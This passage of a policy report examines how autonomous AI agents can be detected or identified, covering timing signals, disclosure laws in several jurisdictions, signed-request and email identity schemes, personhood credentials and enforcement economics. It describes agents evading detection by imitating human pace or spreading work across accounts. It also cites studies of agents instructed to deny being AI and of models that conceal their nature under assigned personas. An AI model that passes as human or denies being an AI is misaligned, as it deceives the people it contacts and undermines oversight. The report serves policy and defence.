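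Zhang and colleagues' results support this view for Prolific but not for every platform. The typing rules flagged three of the 200 Prolific participants. All three could have been human, because finding no false positives in a sample of 211 people is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 1.4%. False positives can't explain the 37% flagged on Mechanical Turk, though some of those flagged may have been people who copied answers from a chatbot. None of these figures would include an agent as good as the seventh expert's, but Zhang and colleagues think such agents are rare because they lose money.

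### What imitation costs

Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, interviewed three experts who all doubted that temporal patterns could be a primary way to detect autonomous AI. An agent could randomise its timing, keep human hours, or work at an ordinary pace. Some of these tactics would hamper an agent much more than others, and a signal is more likely to last if imitating it makes an agent less useful.

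| Signal | What the operator gives up |
|---|---|
| Reply speed | A few minutes per message, which rarely matters in email |
| Regular intervals | Almost nothing |
| Many follow-ups | The few replies that later reminders would have brought |
| Pointer and scroll events | Development work at the start, then little per visit |
| Fast reading and typing | Several minutes per page |
| Activity at night | Up to a third of the day |
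| High volume | Much of the reason for using an agent |

Delaying replies is the easiest form of imitation in practice as well as in theory. Jones and Bergen needed only a one-line formula to set the delay in their Turing tests.

An agent that imitates a person's slow pace, rest and low volume together loses far more output than one that imitates only one of them. Suppose an agent takes one minute to handle an email and write a 150-word reply, so that it could answer 1,440 emails in 24 hours. An average person would need 3 minutes and 43 seconds just to read a 200-word email and type a reply of that length. At that speed, working eight hours a day, the agent could answer only 129 emails, or 9% as many. An operator who used the agent to get through more work than one person can do would lose most of the benefit.

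How much an agent loses by imitating human timing depends on its job. Gressel and colleagues' WhatsApp agent lost very little by going quiet overnight, since the people it was chatting with were mostly asleep. A romance scam takes weeks, so a few minutes' delay per message makes no difference to the operator. By contrast, an agent that offers instant customer support or races other buyers for concert tickets would lose much of its value if it acted as slowly as a person.

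The most important exception is that an operator can spread the work over many accounts. Eleven or twelve accounts, each answering 129 emails a day, would together do about as much as the original agent, though the operator would pay for the extra accounts. Each account would look like one busy person, so a test of volume or rest would not flag it.

A platform may still be able to connect the accounts, as with the four Moltbook accounts that repeatedly commented within seconds of one another, but an individual recipient usually has contact with only one account. If the accounts are not connected, the difficulty of using several depends on how hard it is to open another. Rilla and colleagues recommend stronger identity and account checks for this reason, and Zhang and colleagues report that Prolific's enrolment procedures appear to prevent anyone from launching large numbers of agents. These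 protections rely on checking who opens an account rather than on the timing of its activity.

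## Laws that require an AI to say what it is

A platform can check who opens an account, but nobody controls who may send an email. Lawmakers have tried to help recipients by requiring disclosure, a statement that the correspondent is an AI. These laws differ widely, so this section applies them all to one invented case. An agent emails a homeowner to sell her solar panels. It signs as "Laura Bennett" and follows up three times when it gets no reply. One company built the agent and sells it, and a solar company, the operator, uses it to find customers.

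| Law | Who has the duty | When | Do the four emails break it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | The agent's builder | Always, unless the AI is obvious | Yes, if the builder didn't design the agent to disclose |
| California SB 1001 | Whoever uses the bot | If they intend to deceive, for a sale or a vote | Doubtful |
| California SB 243 | Companion chatbot platforms | If a reasonable person would be misled | No |
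| California AB 1609, from January 2027 | Businesses with over $500 million in revenue | If a reasonable person is likely to be misled | Possibly, if the solar company is that large |
| Utah | Businesses selling to consumers | If the consumer asks | No, because she hasn't asked |
| Maine | Businesses selling to consumers | If a reasonable consumer may be misled | Yes |
| South Korea | Companies that provide AI products or services | Before use | Unclear |
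| China | AI services, and people who publish AI content | When text could pass as a person's | Probably, by the builder |

### The European rule

Since August 2, 2026, Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act has required the provider of an AI system that interacts directly with people to design it so that they learn they are dealing with an AI. A provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. The solar company is only a "deployer", the Act's term for someone who uses a system professionally.

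The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain what this means for agents. An agent that manages correspondence has to disclose that it is an AI and on whose behalf it is acting. Disclosing whom it was acting for would have answered Kgomo's question about who was responsible for the pitch from "Christopher". The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but regulators will probably follow them.

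If a provider can't predict when its agent will interact with people, it must build and instruct the agent to disclose that it is an AI whenever such contact is reasonably likely. One of the Commission's examples is an AI label at the top of an email. Describing the sender as an "assistant" is too vague, and a hidden watermark isn't enough because the recipient can't see it. The agent must also say that it is an AI when someone asks.

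A cold email can count as an interaction, because the human doesn't have to start the exchange. But the recipient must have some way to respond, so an agent that sends announcements from a no-reply address might fall outside the rule.

The notice must come with the first interaction at the latest. The agent writing as "Laura Bennett" can't leave it until the third follow-up, when the homeowner has begun to show interest. If the first email had a prominent notice, the follow-ups might not need one, since the Commission considers a single prominent notice sufficient in most situations. But the Commission also expects a notice at the start of each session, and it is unclear whether a reminder two weeks later starts a new session. If the homeowner's husband takes over the correspondence, he needs his own notice.

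The rule classifies the five kinds of email sender fairly clearly. Out-of-office replies and other fixed scripts are exempt because they are not AI systems. A person who has an AI draft an email is also exempt if they review it properly before sending it. Agents are covered whether they run alone or someone has just prompted them.

The law is harder to apply when a person must approve an agent's messages. The Commission warns that the mere possibility of human review doesn't remove the duty to disclose, so emails probably still count as an AI's if an employee approves 200 of them an hour without reading them. The homeowner can't see whether anyone read an email carefully before approving it, and the arrival time may not help, since both kinds of email may arrive at nine in the morning.

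### Who is responsible when the operator removes the label?

Suppose the agent normally labels its emails, but the solar company tells it to drop the label and sign as Laura Bennett. Article 50(1) puts no duty on the company. Article 50's duties for deployers concern emotion recognition, biometric categorisation, deepfakes, and published text on matters of public interest, and a private sales email involves none of these.

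The provider remains responsible for keeping people informed throughout the system's life, whoever uses it, so the provider has a reason to make the label hard to remove. EU consumer law on misleading sales practices could also apply to the solar company, though the Commission discusses that law mainly for products that are themselves AI-driven.

It is unclear how Article 50 applies to home-made agents. Many OpenClaw owners combine an open-source harness with a commercial model and write the instructions themselves. Open-source components are exempt from Article 50 but open-source AI systems are not, and it isn't obvious which of these a harness is. The owner may also count as the provider of the finished agent. If so, the Act's exemption for purely personal activity would not apply, because it covers only deployers. Few hobbyists are likely to know that they might be providers.

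Providers outside the EU must comply if people use their system's output in the EU. However, incidental or unforeseeable use there doesn't by itself oblige a foreign provider to comply if it never offered its system on the EU market. This exception could cover an American hobbyist whose agent happens to email someone in Lisbon, but not a company that sells its agent to European businesses.

Systems developed and used solely for research are exempt. The Commission gives the example of testing whether people can tell an AI from a human in spoken conversation. Experiments like the Turing tests by Jones and Bergen can therefore continue without a label telling participants which speaker is the AI.

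### When an AI is obvious

A provider doesn't have to disclose an AI that would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person. The Commission would limit this exception to cases where there is "almost no doubt". The exception covers a coding assistant available only to professional developers, but not a helpdesk chatbot whose answers people may take for human ones. It doesn't apply merely because people generally know such systems exist.

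The provider would probably fail if it argued that the agent's timing made it obvious that it was an AI, even if the agent had answered the homeowner's questions within five seconds at three in the morning. People often overlook or misread an AI's timing, and even a very fast reply could be a template. The Commission also won't accept the exception if the audience includes vulnerable people for whom the AI is less obvious, and a solar company that emails homeowners will reach many elderly people.

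### Dates and fines

The EU changed the AI Act just before Article 50 took effect. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the amending regulation entered into force on July 27, 2026, and delayed several of the Act's main obligations. It didn't delay Article 50(1). Only a neighbouring rule, which requires providers to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, gave older systems a grace period, until December 2.

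Authorities can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. A startup with a turnover of €2 million risks a fine of up to €60,000, while a company with a turnover of €1 billion risks up to €30 million. Anyone can file a complaint, including the homeowner, but she would first have to suspect that Laura Bennett was an AI.

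EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports that the Commission and national authorities began enforcing the rules on August 2. Four months is too short a time to judge how seriously they will pursue undisclosed agents.

### California and the problem of intent

California's bot law, SB 1001, took effect in July 2019. *I Am Robot* (Menaldo, 2019) described it as the first of its kind in the United States. The law applies to the person who uses a bot, so the solar company would be responsible rather than the builder. It is much harder to break than the European law. Under *Business and Professions Code section 17941* (Public.Law), the user must intend to mislead someone about the bot's artificial identity in order to knowingly deceive them about the content of the communication. The aim must also be to encourage a sale or influence a vote.

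The human name is good evidence that the solar company intended to mislead the homeowner about who was writing, but deception about the content is harder to show. If the panels exist and the price is correct, the company can argue that it deceived her only about the author. A prosecutor could reply that Laura Bennett's identity is part of the content of a personal email from her, but it isn't clear that a court would agree.

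Intent is also hard to apply as a test to autonomous agents. The solar company may have told the agent only to find customers, and the agent may have made up the name. MJ Rathbun's operator said they hadn't read the post attacking Shambaugh before it went online. An operator who pays that little attention may have no intention about what the agent claims to be.

The law may not cover email, because it applies to communication "online", which California defines as appearing on a public-facing website or application. A private email hardly fits this definition, though a forum post does. The same definition appears in AGORA's *California AB 410* (2025), the text of a bill to amend the bot law. That bill stalled in committee in August 2025, according to LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2025).

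SB 1001 sets no fine of its own. Prosecutors would have to use the state's unfair competition law, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, or up to $10,000 if each of the four emails counted separately. SB 1001 doesn't seem to have led to any well-known enforcement case in seven years, which is unsurprising because it requires proof of the user's intent. A user who clearly discloses the bot is not liable.

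Under California's newer laws, disclosure depends on whether a reasonable person would be misled rather than on intent, but each law covers only certain chatbots. SB 243, signed in October 2025, covers companion chatbots, which can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship. It excludes bots that a business uses only for customer service or its own operations (GovBuddy, *SB 243*, 2025), so it probably doesn't cover a sales agent. Someone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, an option the other two California laws don't offer.

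An agent that runs a romance scam comes closer to the definition of a companion. But the duty falls on whoever offers a companion platform to users, and a scammer's victim on WhatsApp didn't sign up for one. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* also describes continuing uncertainty about which general-purpose chatbots SB 243 covers. The two amendments the governor signed in September 2026 don't address these scams. The more substantial one adds risk assessments, independent audits and age verification to protect children, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026).

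AB 1609 comes closer to the Laura Bennett case. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, as Focal News' *California's 2027 Law Blitz* (2026) reports, and bars businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue from presenting a customer service chatbot as human. The text in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026) includes service to prospective customers, so a sales agent that also answers questions might qualify. But the law defines a customer as someone whose account address is in California, and the recipient of a cold email has no account.

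The ban on posing as a human doesn't mention customers, so it might apply anyway. The penalty is up to $5,000 for the first violation and $10,000 for each later one. If each email counted as a separate violation, Laura Bennett's four would cost up to $35,000. Only public prosecutors can bring a case, and most companies that send cold emails are far below the revenue limit.

### Utah, Maine, South Korea and China

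The law firm ZwillGen describes notices that a chatbot is an AI as a common requirement and lists Utah and Maine among the places that have one, though the two states' rules work quite differently. In Utah, a business that uses generative AI in a consumer transaction must disclose it if the consumer clearly asks whether they are dealing with a person. Only licensed professionals, such as doctors, must disclose it without being asked, and only in high-risk conversations. The fine is up to $2,500 per violation. The rule therefore protects consumers who are suspicious enough to ask, but not a homeowner who ignores four AI-written emails from a solar company.

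Maine's law, in force since September 2025, covers chatbots and other computer technology that a business uses to deal with consumers. If the technology may mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking they are dealing with a human, the business must clearly tell them that they are not. Prosecutors don't have to prove intent, and the consumer doesn't have to ask. Of the American laws here, this one fits Laura Bennett's case best. It wouldn't help a company that received the same emails, because a company is not a consumer.

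South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. Companies that provide AI products or services must tell users in advance that the product or service uses generative AI, and must label its output. But the agent's user is the solar company, which already knows it bought an AI, and not the homeowner who receives the text. The label might reach her, although in some cases a label that only software can read is enough. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

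China mainly regulates AI-generated content rather than correspondents. Under rules from 2023, services that simulate a person's writing or conversation must label the result conspicuously if it could confuse the public. More detailed rules, in force since September 2025, require a visible label on AI-generated text and a hidden one in the file's metadata. They also require people who publish such text online to declare it. A provider may leave out the visible label at a user's request if the user accepts responsibility for labelling and the provider keeps a record for six months. The solar company could request this and then not add a label, much as it could switch the label off in Europe.

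### Whether agents disclose themselves

The *2025 AI Agent Index*, by Leon Staufer and colleagues, examined 30 prominent agents and found that 21 had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AIs. Some of the 21 may disclose it anyway, since the researchers relied largely on public documentation. The index also predates the European rule, so it indicates how much the industry had to change to comply, not how many companies now break the law.

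Recipients can ask whether they are writing to an AI, and both the European guidelines and Utah's law depend partly on an honest answer. In an early test, *The R-U-A-Robot Dataset* (2021), Gros, Li and Yu collected more than 2,500 ways of asking whether someone is a robot and found that systems of the time often failed to confirm that they were not human. Those systems were much weaker than current models, and many probably didn't understand the question.

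Modern models understand the question "Are you an AI?", but an operator's instructions can change their answer. Alex Diep's 2025 audit, *Self-Transparency Failures in Expert-Persona LLMs*, gave 16 open-weight models the role of a professional and asked how they had acquired their expertise. At the first question, the models disclosed that they were AIs in 30.8% of trials when playing a financial adviser, but in only 3.5% when playing a neurosurgeon. Disclosure depended far more on the particular model than on its size. The audit's questions were less direct than "Are you an AI?", so the models would probably have disclosed more often if asked outright.

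Diep also told the models they were allowed to disclose their nature, which raised the disclosure rate from 23.7% to 65.8%. Evidently the models could answer honestly, but their assigned role made them less likely to. This supports the European choice to put the duty on providers, because a sentence in the standing instructions can make a large difference. But an operator might easily undo the provider's work by adding another sentence.

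An operator can also tell an agent to deny being an AI, as Gressel and colleagues did. Asking such an agent whether it is an AI is worse than not asking, because a false denial may reassure the recipient. An admission is much more informative than a denial, because few people would claim to be an AI in reply to a sincere question, though some might as a joke.

### What disclosure costs the sender

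The best-known evidence that disclosure reduces sales comes from a field experiment that Xueming Luo and colleagues (not the team that studied Moltbook agents and their owners) published in 2019. More than 6,200 customers of a financial company received a sales call about a loan, either from a person or from a voice bot. Bots that didn't disclose that they were machines sold as much as experienced salespeople and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When the bot disclosed this at the start of the call, purchases fell by almost 80%. Customers became curt and judged the bot less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although it used the same script.

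The loss was smaller when the bot disclosed its nature later in the call. A seller would prefer later disclosure, but the European rule requires the notice at the first interaction.

The 80% figure is now mostly of historical interest, because few people in 2019 had talked to a capable bot, and Luo and colleagues found that customers with previous experience of AI reacted less negatively. A phone call also differs from an email, because a customer can hang up as soon as they hear the word "bot", while someone who opens a labelled email may at least glance at the offer.

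In a 2025 experiment, Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies. Some participants read that an AI had written the message, others read that a human expert had, and a third group saw no label. The messages shifted opinions by almost ten percentage points on average. The labels made no significant difference to that shift, although nearly everyone who saw a label believed it. But the participants had a reason to read the message because they were taking part in a survey. The experiment couldn't measure how often people would delete a labelled email unread.

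Labels matter more when the message is personal. In nine studies with over 6,000 participants, also published in 2025, Rubin and colleagues gave people AI-written responses to their emotional experiences. People found the responses more empathetic and supportive if they believed a human had written them. This suggests that disclosure would reduce the appeal of an AI companion or a romance scam more than that of an offer of solar panels, where price matters more than sympathy.

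Disclosure also has a downside for people who only use AI to help them write. In 13 experiments that Schilke and Reimann reported in 2025, people who disclosed their use of AI were trusted less than those who kept quiet, and people whom someone else exposed were trusted even less. An honest sender with a reputation to protect therefore has to weigh the small but certain loss of trust from disclosing against the larger loss they might suffer if exposed. A scammer who changes names every week can ignore the risk of exposure.

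As an invented example, suppose the solar company sends 10,000 emails, one recipient in 200 buys, and each sale earns $200. The campaign earns $10,000. A label that reduces sales by a fifth would cost the company $2,000, and a reduction like the one in 2019 would cost $8,000. The company keeps this money by leaving out the label, and a competitor that leaves it out can afford to send more emails. Whether a fine would change this depends on how likely the company is to be caught.

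An agent can gain even more by not disclosing what it is when other agents do. In 2020, Pennycook and colleagues found that when some false headlines carried a warning, people were more inclined to believe the false headlines without one, which they called the implied truth effect. If most honest agents label their emails, recipients may similarly start to assume that an unlabelled email comes from a person, which would help Laura Bennett, who ignores the law.

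## Signed identities, and whether rules can replace detection

A disclosure is only a sentence, so anyone can type it or delete it. Identification uses a technical credential that the recipient's software can check to establish which agent or operator is acting. Websites now have a usable system for identifying the agents that visit them. Email has most of the necessary parts, and in June 2026 two Google employees proposed a way to combine them.

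### How a website checks a signed request

Bots have long been able to identify themselves. A request to a website usually includes a User-Agent string, a line of text that names the program that sent it. Some companies also publish the internet addresses their bots use. But anyone can copy a User-Agent string, and an address on a cloud platform may pass from one customer to another.

Web Bot Auth uses digital signatures instead. The operator creates a private key, which makes signatures and stays secret, and a public key, which can only check them. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe a process that works roughly like this:

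1. The operator publishes the public key on its own web domain.
2. When the agent requests a page, its software signs a short text containing the site's name, the location of the public key, and the times at which the signature was made and expires.
3. The agent sends the signature and these details along with the request.
4. The site fetches the public key, or uses a saved copy, and checks that the signature matches and has not expired.
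5. The site decides whether to admit the agent, slow it down or block it.

If an impostor claims to be OpenAI's agent and points to OpenAI's public key, the check fails, because the impostor doesn't have the private key.

The minimum signature covers the site's name but not the page, so anyone who obtains a copy can reuse it elsewhere on the same site until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend a limit of 24 hours, and the signature in their example lasts about three hours. The minimum signature also doesn't cover text that the agent submits through a form, unless the agent adds a digest, a short fingerprint of the content. So by default, a signed forum reply proves that the agent contacted the forum, but not that it wrote the reply.

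A stolen key is harder to deal with. The operator can remove the public key from its domain, but sites that have saved a copy will accept the thief's signatures until they refresh it.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that a holder of the private key signed the request. Meunier and Major stress that it doesn't show who runs the agent, whether the agent is harmless, or whether it has permission to do what it does. A spammer can register a domain, publish a key and sign every request correctly. If a site blocks that domain, the spammer can register another. The protocol is meant for honest operators who want sites to recognise them, and it isn't designed to prevent this kind of abuse.

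The signature doesn't prove that an AI is involved either, because a scripted program can use an agent's authenticated identity, as Xu and Li point out. It also doesn't usually name a person, since Meunier and Major advise against tying keys to individuals because sites could then track them. If iLands signed its agents' visits to a website, the site could confirm that a visit came from iLands but not which owner was responsible.

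A site that receives no signature "has learned nothing about the sender", as Meunier and Major put it, but other visitors' signatures change the group that remains to be judged. Suppose 300 of a site's 1,000 visitors are agents and 200 of them sign. Agents then make up 100 of the 800 unsigned visitors, or 12.5%. The detector from the earlier examples, with a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 5%, flags 95 of these agents and 35 of the 700 humans. Its precision falls from 89% to 73%, although it flags the same number of humans as before. Precision would fall further if the unsigned agents were also better at hiding, which seems likely.

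### Progress and adoption

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, has a working group for this. According to its charter in *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, the group planned to send its main specifications for approval in April 2026 and its operational advice in August. It is behind schedule, since Meunier and Major's document only became a working-group draft in September. That version expires on March 5, 2027, unless a newer one replaces it.

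The charter also excludes several things from the group's scope, including email, tracking the reputation of bots, and distinguishing people from bots that don't take part. A finished standard would therefore make it no easier to tell whether an unsigned visitor is a bot.

Companies have started using the protocol anyway. Staufer and colleagues found that only one of the 30 agents in their index, ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests at the end of 2025. Seven published stable User-Agent strings and address ranges. Six instead used strings like those of an ordinary Chrome browser, over home or local connections.

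Google followed in 2026. Its *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* says Google is testing the protocol with some agents that run on its own servers, doesn't yet sign all of their requests, and wants sites to keep checking IP addresses as well. According to the security company CHEQ, Shopify announced in May that it signs its agents' requests, which qualifies them for higher rate limits.

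Several large companies can check signatures on behalf of websites. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* introduces a category for agents that individual users direct, where the remote browser service signs the requests. Akamai lets each customer decide whether to allow, challenge, delay or block a verified bot. The firewall of AWS (2025), Amazon's cloud business, lets verified AI agents through automatically. Letting them through by default is sensible only if somebody has vetted them, because a signature is no evidence of good conduct.

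Signing is easiest for agents that run on a company's servers, where the private key can stay secret. It is harder for agents that run on their owners' laptops. If every copy of a browser extension contained the same private key, a user could extract it and sign anything in the company's name. Owners could create their own keys, but someone running OpenClaw at home would then need a domain to publish the public key, and would gain little unless sites treated signed agents better.

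### Email signatures and labels

Email has had signatures for much longer. With DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), the sender's mail server signs the message body and selected headers, such as the subject and the sender's address. The receiving server looks up the signing domain's public key and uses it to check the signature. A related system, DMARC, checks that the domain in the visible sender address matches an authenticated domain.

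If an email passes both checks, the recipient knows which domain it came from and that nobody has changed the signed parts, but not whether a person wrote it. The solar company's emails from "Laura Bennett" would pass. So would an impersonator's emails from a free Gmail account, because Google's signature identifies gmail.com, not the person who chose the display name.

Automatic email has also had its own label since Moore (2004) defined the Auto-Submitted header in *Recommendations for Automatic Responses to Electronic Mail*. Its value is "auto-replied" for an automatic response, such as an out-of-office message, "auto-generated" for other automatic mail, and "no" for a message from a person. Its most important use is to stop two automatic systems from answering each other forever.

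An agent could use this header today, but it would help a human recipient little. It doesn't distinguish an agent from an out-of-office script, and mail programs don't normally display it, so it probably wouldn't satisfy the European rule. An operator who wants replies has a reason to leave the header out, since filters may discard automatic mail and other automatic systems are not supposed to answer it.

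The header also requires the sender's software to determine whether a person wrote the message. In *Add RFC 3834 Auto-Submitted header to emails by default*, developers of the web framework Django discuss whether to add the label to all the email it sends. One objection is that the standard forbids "auto-generated" on messages that people write by hand, which a general-purpose framework can't identify. An email that an AI drafts and a person edits is even harder to classify. In *LLM Email Discussions*, a draft that grew out of a disagreement over AI-assisted email, Farrell and Feng (2026) note that their community has no shared norms for disclosing such help.

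*Agent Attribution Header Fields* (Chuang and Gustafsson, June 2026) proposes a header called Agent-of, which states that an agent sent the email and gives the email address of the person responsible for the agent. A recipient of an unwanted email could then ask that person to stop the agent. A machine-readable header can describe more complicated arrangements. Under the proposal, an agent that creates another agent should pass on the responsible person's details.

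A malicious sender might name an innocent person as responsible, so the receiving server must check that the domain of the named person's address matches the domain that signed the email. This would stop an agent on a rented domain from naming a stranger at a university. It would also stop an honest hobbyist's agent on the same domain from giving its owner's usual Gmail address. The owner could create an address on the agent's domain, but a recipient would learn nothing from it about who the owner was.

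An agent could still falsely name another user of the same mail provider as its owner. If both had Gmail accounts, the domains would match, and the email would pass unless Google checked the claim itself. Chuang and Gustafsson acknowledge that the headers are only the sender's claims. Their proposal is an individual draft rather than a standard, and it expires on December 21, 2026, unless they renew it.

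### IDs for agents

A domain is a coarse identity, because one company may run millions of agents. Alan Chan and colleagues proposed in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) to give each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, its own ID, linked to information that other parties can look up. They compare this to aircraft, where a record can cover one particular Boeing 747 or every plane of that model. They consider IDs most useful where AI systems can have a large effect, such as when they contact real people.

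An ID of this kind could have helped Scott Shambaugh after the agent MJ Rathbun attacked him. He had an account name and an activity log, but no way to find the operator or have the agent stopped. With an ID, he could have reported the instance to the company that hosted it, and an investigator could have asked that company for its records. But the operator had set the agent up privately, and a scheme that depends on large companies to issue IDs would probably miss such agents unless GitHub refused agents without an ID. To do that, GitHub would have to recognise them as agents.

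Newer proposals build on the same web requests as Web Bot Auth. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) suggests headers in which an agent names itself and the user it represents, though the user can remain anonymous. A token links the agent to the user's existing account, so the agent can, for example, read articles the user has paid for. The IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026) describes a card on which an operator lists an agent's keys, purpose and expected request rate. A site can compare the stated rate with the actual one without deciding whether the visitor is human.

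Detailed IDs reduce privacy. If an agent used the same ID everywhere, the sites it visited could combine their records and reconstruct much of its owner's day. A new ID for each session avoids this, but sites then can't recognise an agent that misbehaved yesterday unless the issuer connects the two sessions for them.

### Asking people to prove that they are human

The reverse approach is to give credentials to people instead of agents. In *Personhood credentials* (2024), Steven Adler and colleagues describe a system with two requirements. An issuer, such as a government, gives each person at most one credential, and nobody can use the credential to trace that person from one site to another.

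Suppose a woman shows her passport to an issuer and receives a credential on her phone. When she joins a forum, her phone proves mathematically that it holds a valid credential without revealing which one, and the forum receives a pseudonym that works only there. If she tries to open a second account, it receives the same pseudonym and can refuse. A shop receives a different pseudonym, so the forum and the shop can't match her accounts, even if they compare records with the issuer.

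Cloudflare is working with the makers of Firefox, Chrome and Edge on something similar, a planned protocol called PACT that would give users anonymous "personhood" tokens (*Web browsers and Cloudflare team up to authenticate human traffic*, 2026).

The mathematics protects privacy less well if a site collects other data, such as typing rhythm. A site could also ask for real names once most of its users had credentials. The issuer would know who had applied for a credential, even if it couldn't track them afterwards.

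Some people would have no credential because they lack identity documents, don't own a suitable phone, or refuse to give an issuer their data. A site that required a credential would exclude all of them, equivalent to a 100% false positive rate for this group. Having several issuers with different requirements would help, but one person could then collect a credential from each and open more accounts as the number of issuers grew.

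A credential also doesn't prove that its owner is at the keyboard. The owner can lend it to an agent or sell access to it, and the site will still receive a valid proof. With a single issuer, however, the operator needs a different person for every account. Spreading one fast agent's work over twelve accounts, as in the earlier example, would require twelve people. If each charged $10 a month, an invented figure, the disguise would cost $120 a month. That may not deter a profitable business, but an operator who wanted 10,000 accounts would have to recruit 10,000 people, any of whom might reveal the scheme.

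Credentials are therefore much better at limiting how many accounts an operator can run than at showing who is writing. Lending them can even be useful if it is done openly. Adler and colleagues suggest that people could use credentials to vouch for their agents, so that a site would know a real person stood behind an agent without knowing who.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

The best-known legal dispute about unidentified agents is over Perplexity's Comet browser, which has an AI assistant that can buy things for its user on Amazon. The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?* explains that the assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating Amazon's site. The assistant works inside the user's browser and account, so Amazon can't easily tell it from the customer.

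Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *Ninth Circuit Weighs AI Shopping Fraud Case* (2026), one of its complaints was that Perplexity failed to disclose when Comet's agent was shopping. Perplexity's general answer to such demands is that AI assistants "work just like a human assistant", an argument Staufer and colleagues quote from its defence of agents that ignore the instructions websites publish for bots.

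The lawsuit relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law, and a similar Californian law. Both concern access to computers without authorisation, so the courts had to decide who was accessing Amazon's computers. In early 2026, a district court found that it was probably Perplexity, and temporarily barred Comet's agent from the site. The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals lifted the ban on August 4. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the judges held that a user who gives the agent a task is the one who accesses Amazon's computers.

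In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, McCarthy (2026) welcomed the result and recalled calling the district court's decision "a shockingly poor effort". The digital rights group EFF had also argued that Perplexity did not itself access Amazon's computers. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents* describes a brief that the institute and the ACLU filed against Amazon's broad reading of the laws.

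Amazon then asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, as Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reports. On September 10, the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The lawsuit continues because the August decision sent the case back to the district court.

The ruling concerns the likely outcome of claims under two anti-hacking laws, and Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) notes that the court limited its holding to the facts presented. It doesn't establish a right to send unidentified agents, and a law that required agents to identify themselves could still apply to Comet. But the ruling makes anti-hacking law a poor substitute for such a requirement, at least when the agent works inside the user's browser.

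A court might reach a different conclusion about ChatGPT Agent, because it contacts the shop from a virtual browser on OpenAI's own computers. If so, the law would protect an unsigned agent on a laptop better than a signed agent in a data centre, and companies would have one more reason to build agents that are harder to identify.

### Could rules replace detection?

Several companies and researchers want to rely mainly on agents identifying themselves, though few people argue that rules could replace detection completely. Akamai writes that legitimate agents "can be verified instead of inferred", and *Towards an Agent-First Web* proposes building identification into agents' ordinary requests. A signature check doesn't depend on typing speed or sleep, so it can't misclassify a night-shift nurse as an agent, and an agent can't defeat it by typing like a person. For operators who want their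 agents to be recognised, this is clearly better than guessing from behaviour.

Wang and colleagues argue that sites still need detection because agents identify themselves only voluntarily. A law can make identification compulsory, but somebody then has to find the operators who ignore it. How much this matters depends on what those operators stand to lose. An operator who cares only about money discloses when

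q × F > G

where q is the chance of being caught and fined, F is the penalty, and G is the gain from hiding. If hiding gains $5 per email and the penalty is $2,500, the maximum per violation in Utah, q must exceed 0.2%, or one in 500.

That sounds easy to achieve, but several things have to happen before anyone pays a fine. The chances in this table are invented.

| Step | Chance |
|---|---|
| The recipient suspects that an AI wrote the email | 5% |
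| A suspicious recipient reports it | 2% |
| The authorities trace the operator | 50% |
| They bring a case and win | 10% |
| All four | 0.005% |

The result is one in 20,000, which is 40 times too low. Even if a perfect detector alerted every recipient, q would rise only to 0.1%, half of what the law needs, because detection is only one of the four steps.

The calculation changes for a large campaign. If the operator sends 10,000 emails, about ten recipients report one, so the authorities almost certainly hear of the campaign. The chance of a fine is then 50% × 10%, or 5%. If the fine covers all 10,000 emails, it totals $25 million. The expected fine is then $1.25 million, far more than the $50,000 gain, so disclosure is the obvious choice. If the fine covers only the ten reported emails, the expected fine is $1,250 and the operator keeps hiding. A law can therefore work with poor detection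 if one complaint lets the authorities fine the operator for the whole campaign.

This depends on the authorities being able to trace the operator. If they can't, q is zero, and no penalty is large enough. A scammer abroad who changes domains every week is nearly impossible to trace. Better timing analysis wouldn't help, because correctly detecting that an agent wrote the email doesn't identify who ran the agent.

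For commercial products, regulators can skip the first two steps. They can buy the agent, have it email a test address, and check whether it discloses that it is an AI, much as Wang and colleagues recorded commercial agents on their own website. This especially suits the European rule, which puts the duty on the builder. The test wouldn't show what an operator's private instructions had changed, and regulators can't use it on an agent that someone built at home.

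Rewards can sometimes succeed where fines fail. If sites give identified agents better access, as Shopify does with its higher rate limits, the condition becomes

q × F + B > G

where B is the benefit of being recognised. Even an untraceable operator would identify its agent if B were larger than G. But a site can create this benefit only by treating unidentified visitors worse, and most people are unidentified visitors too.

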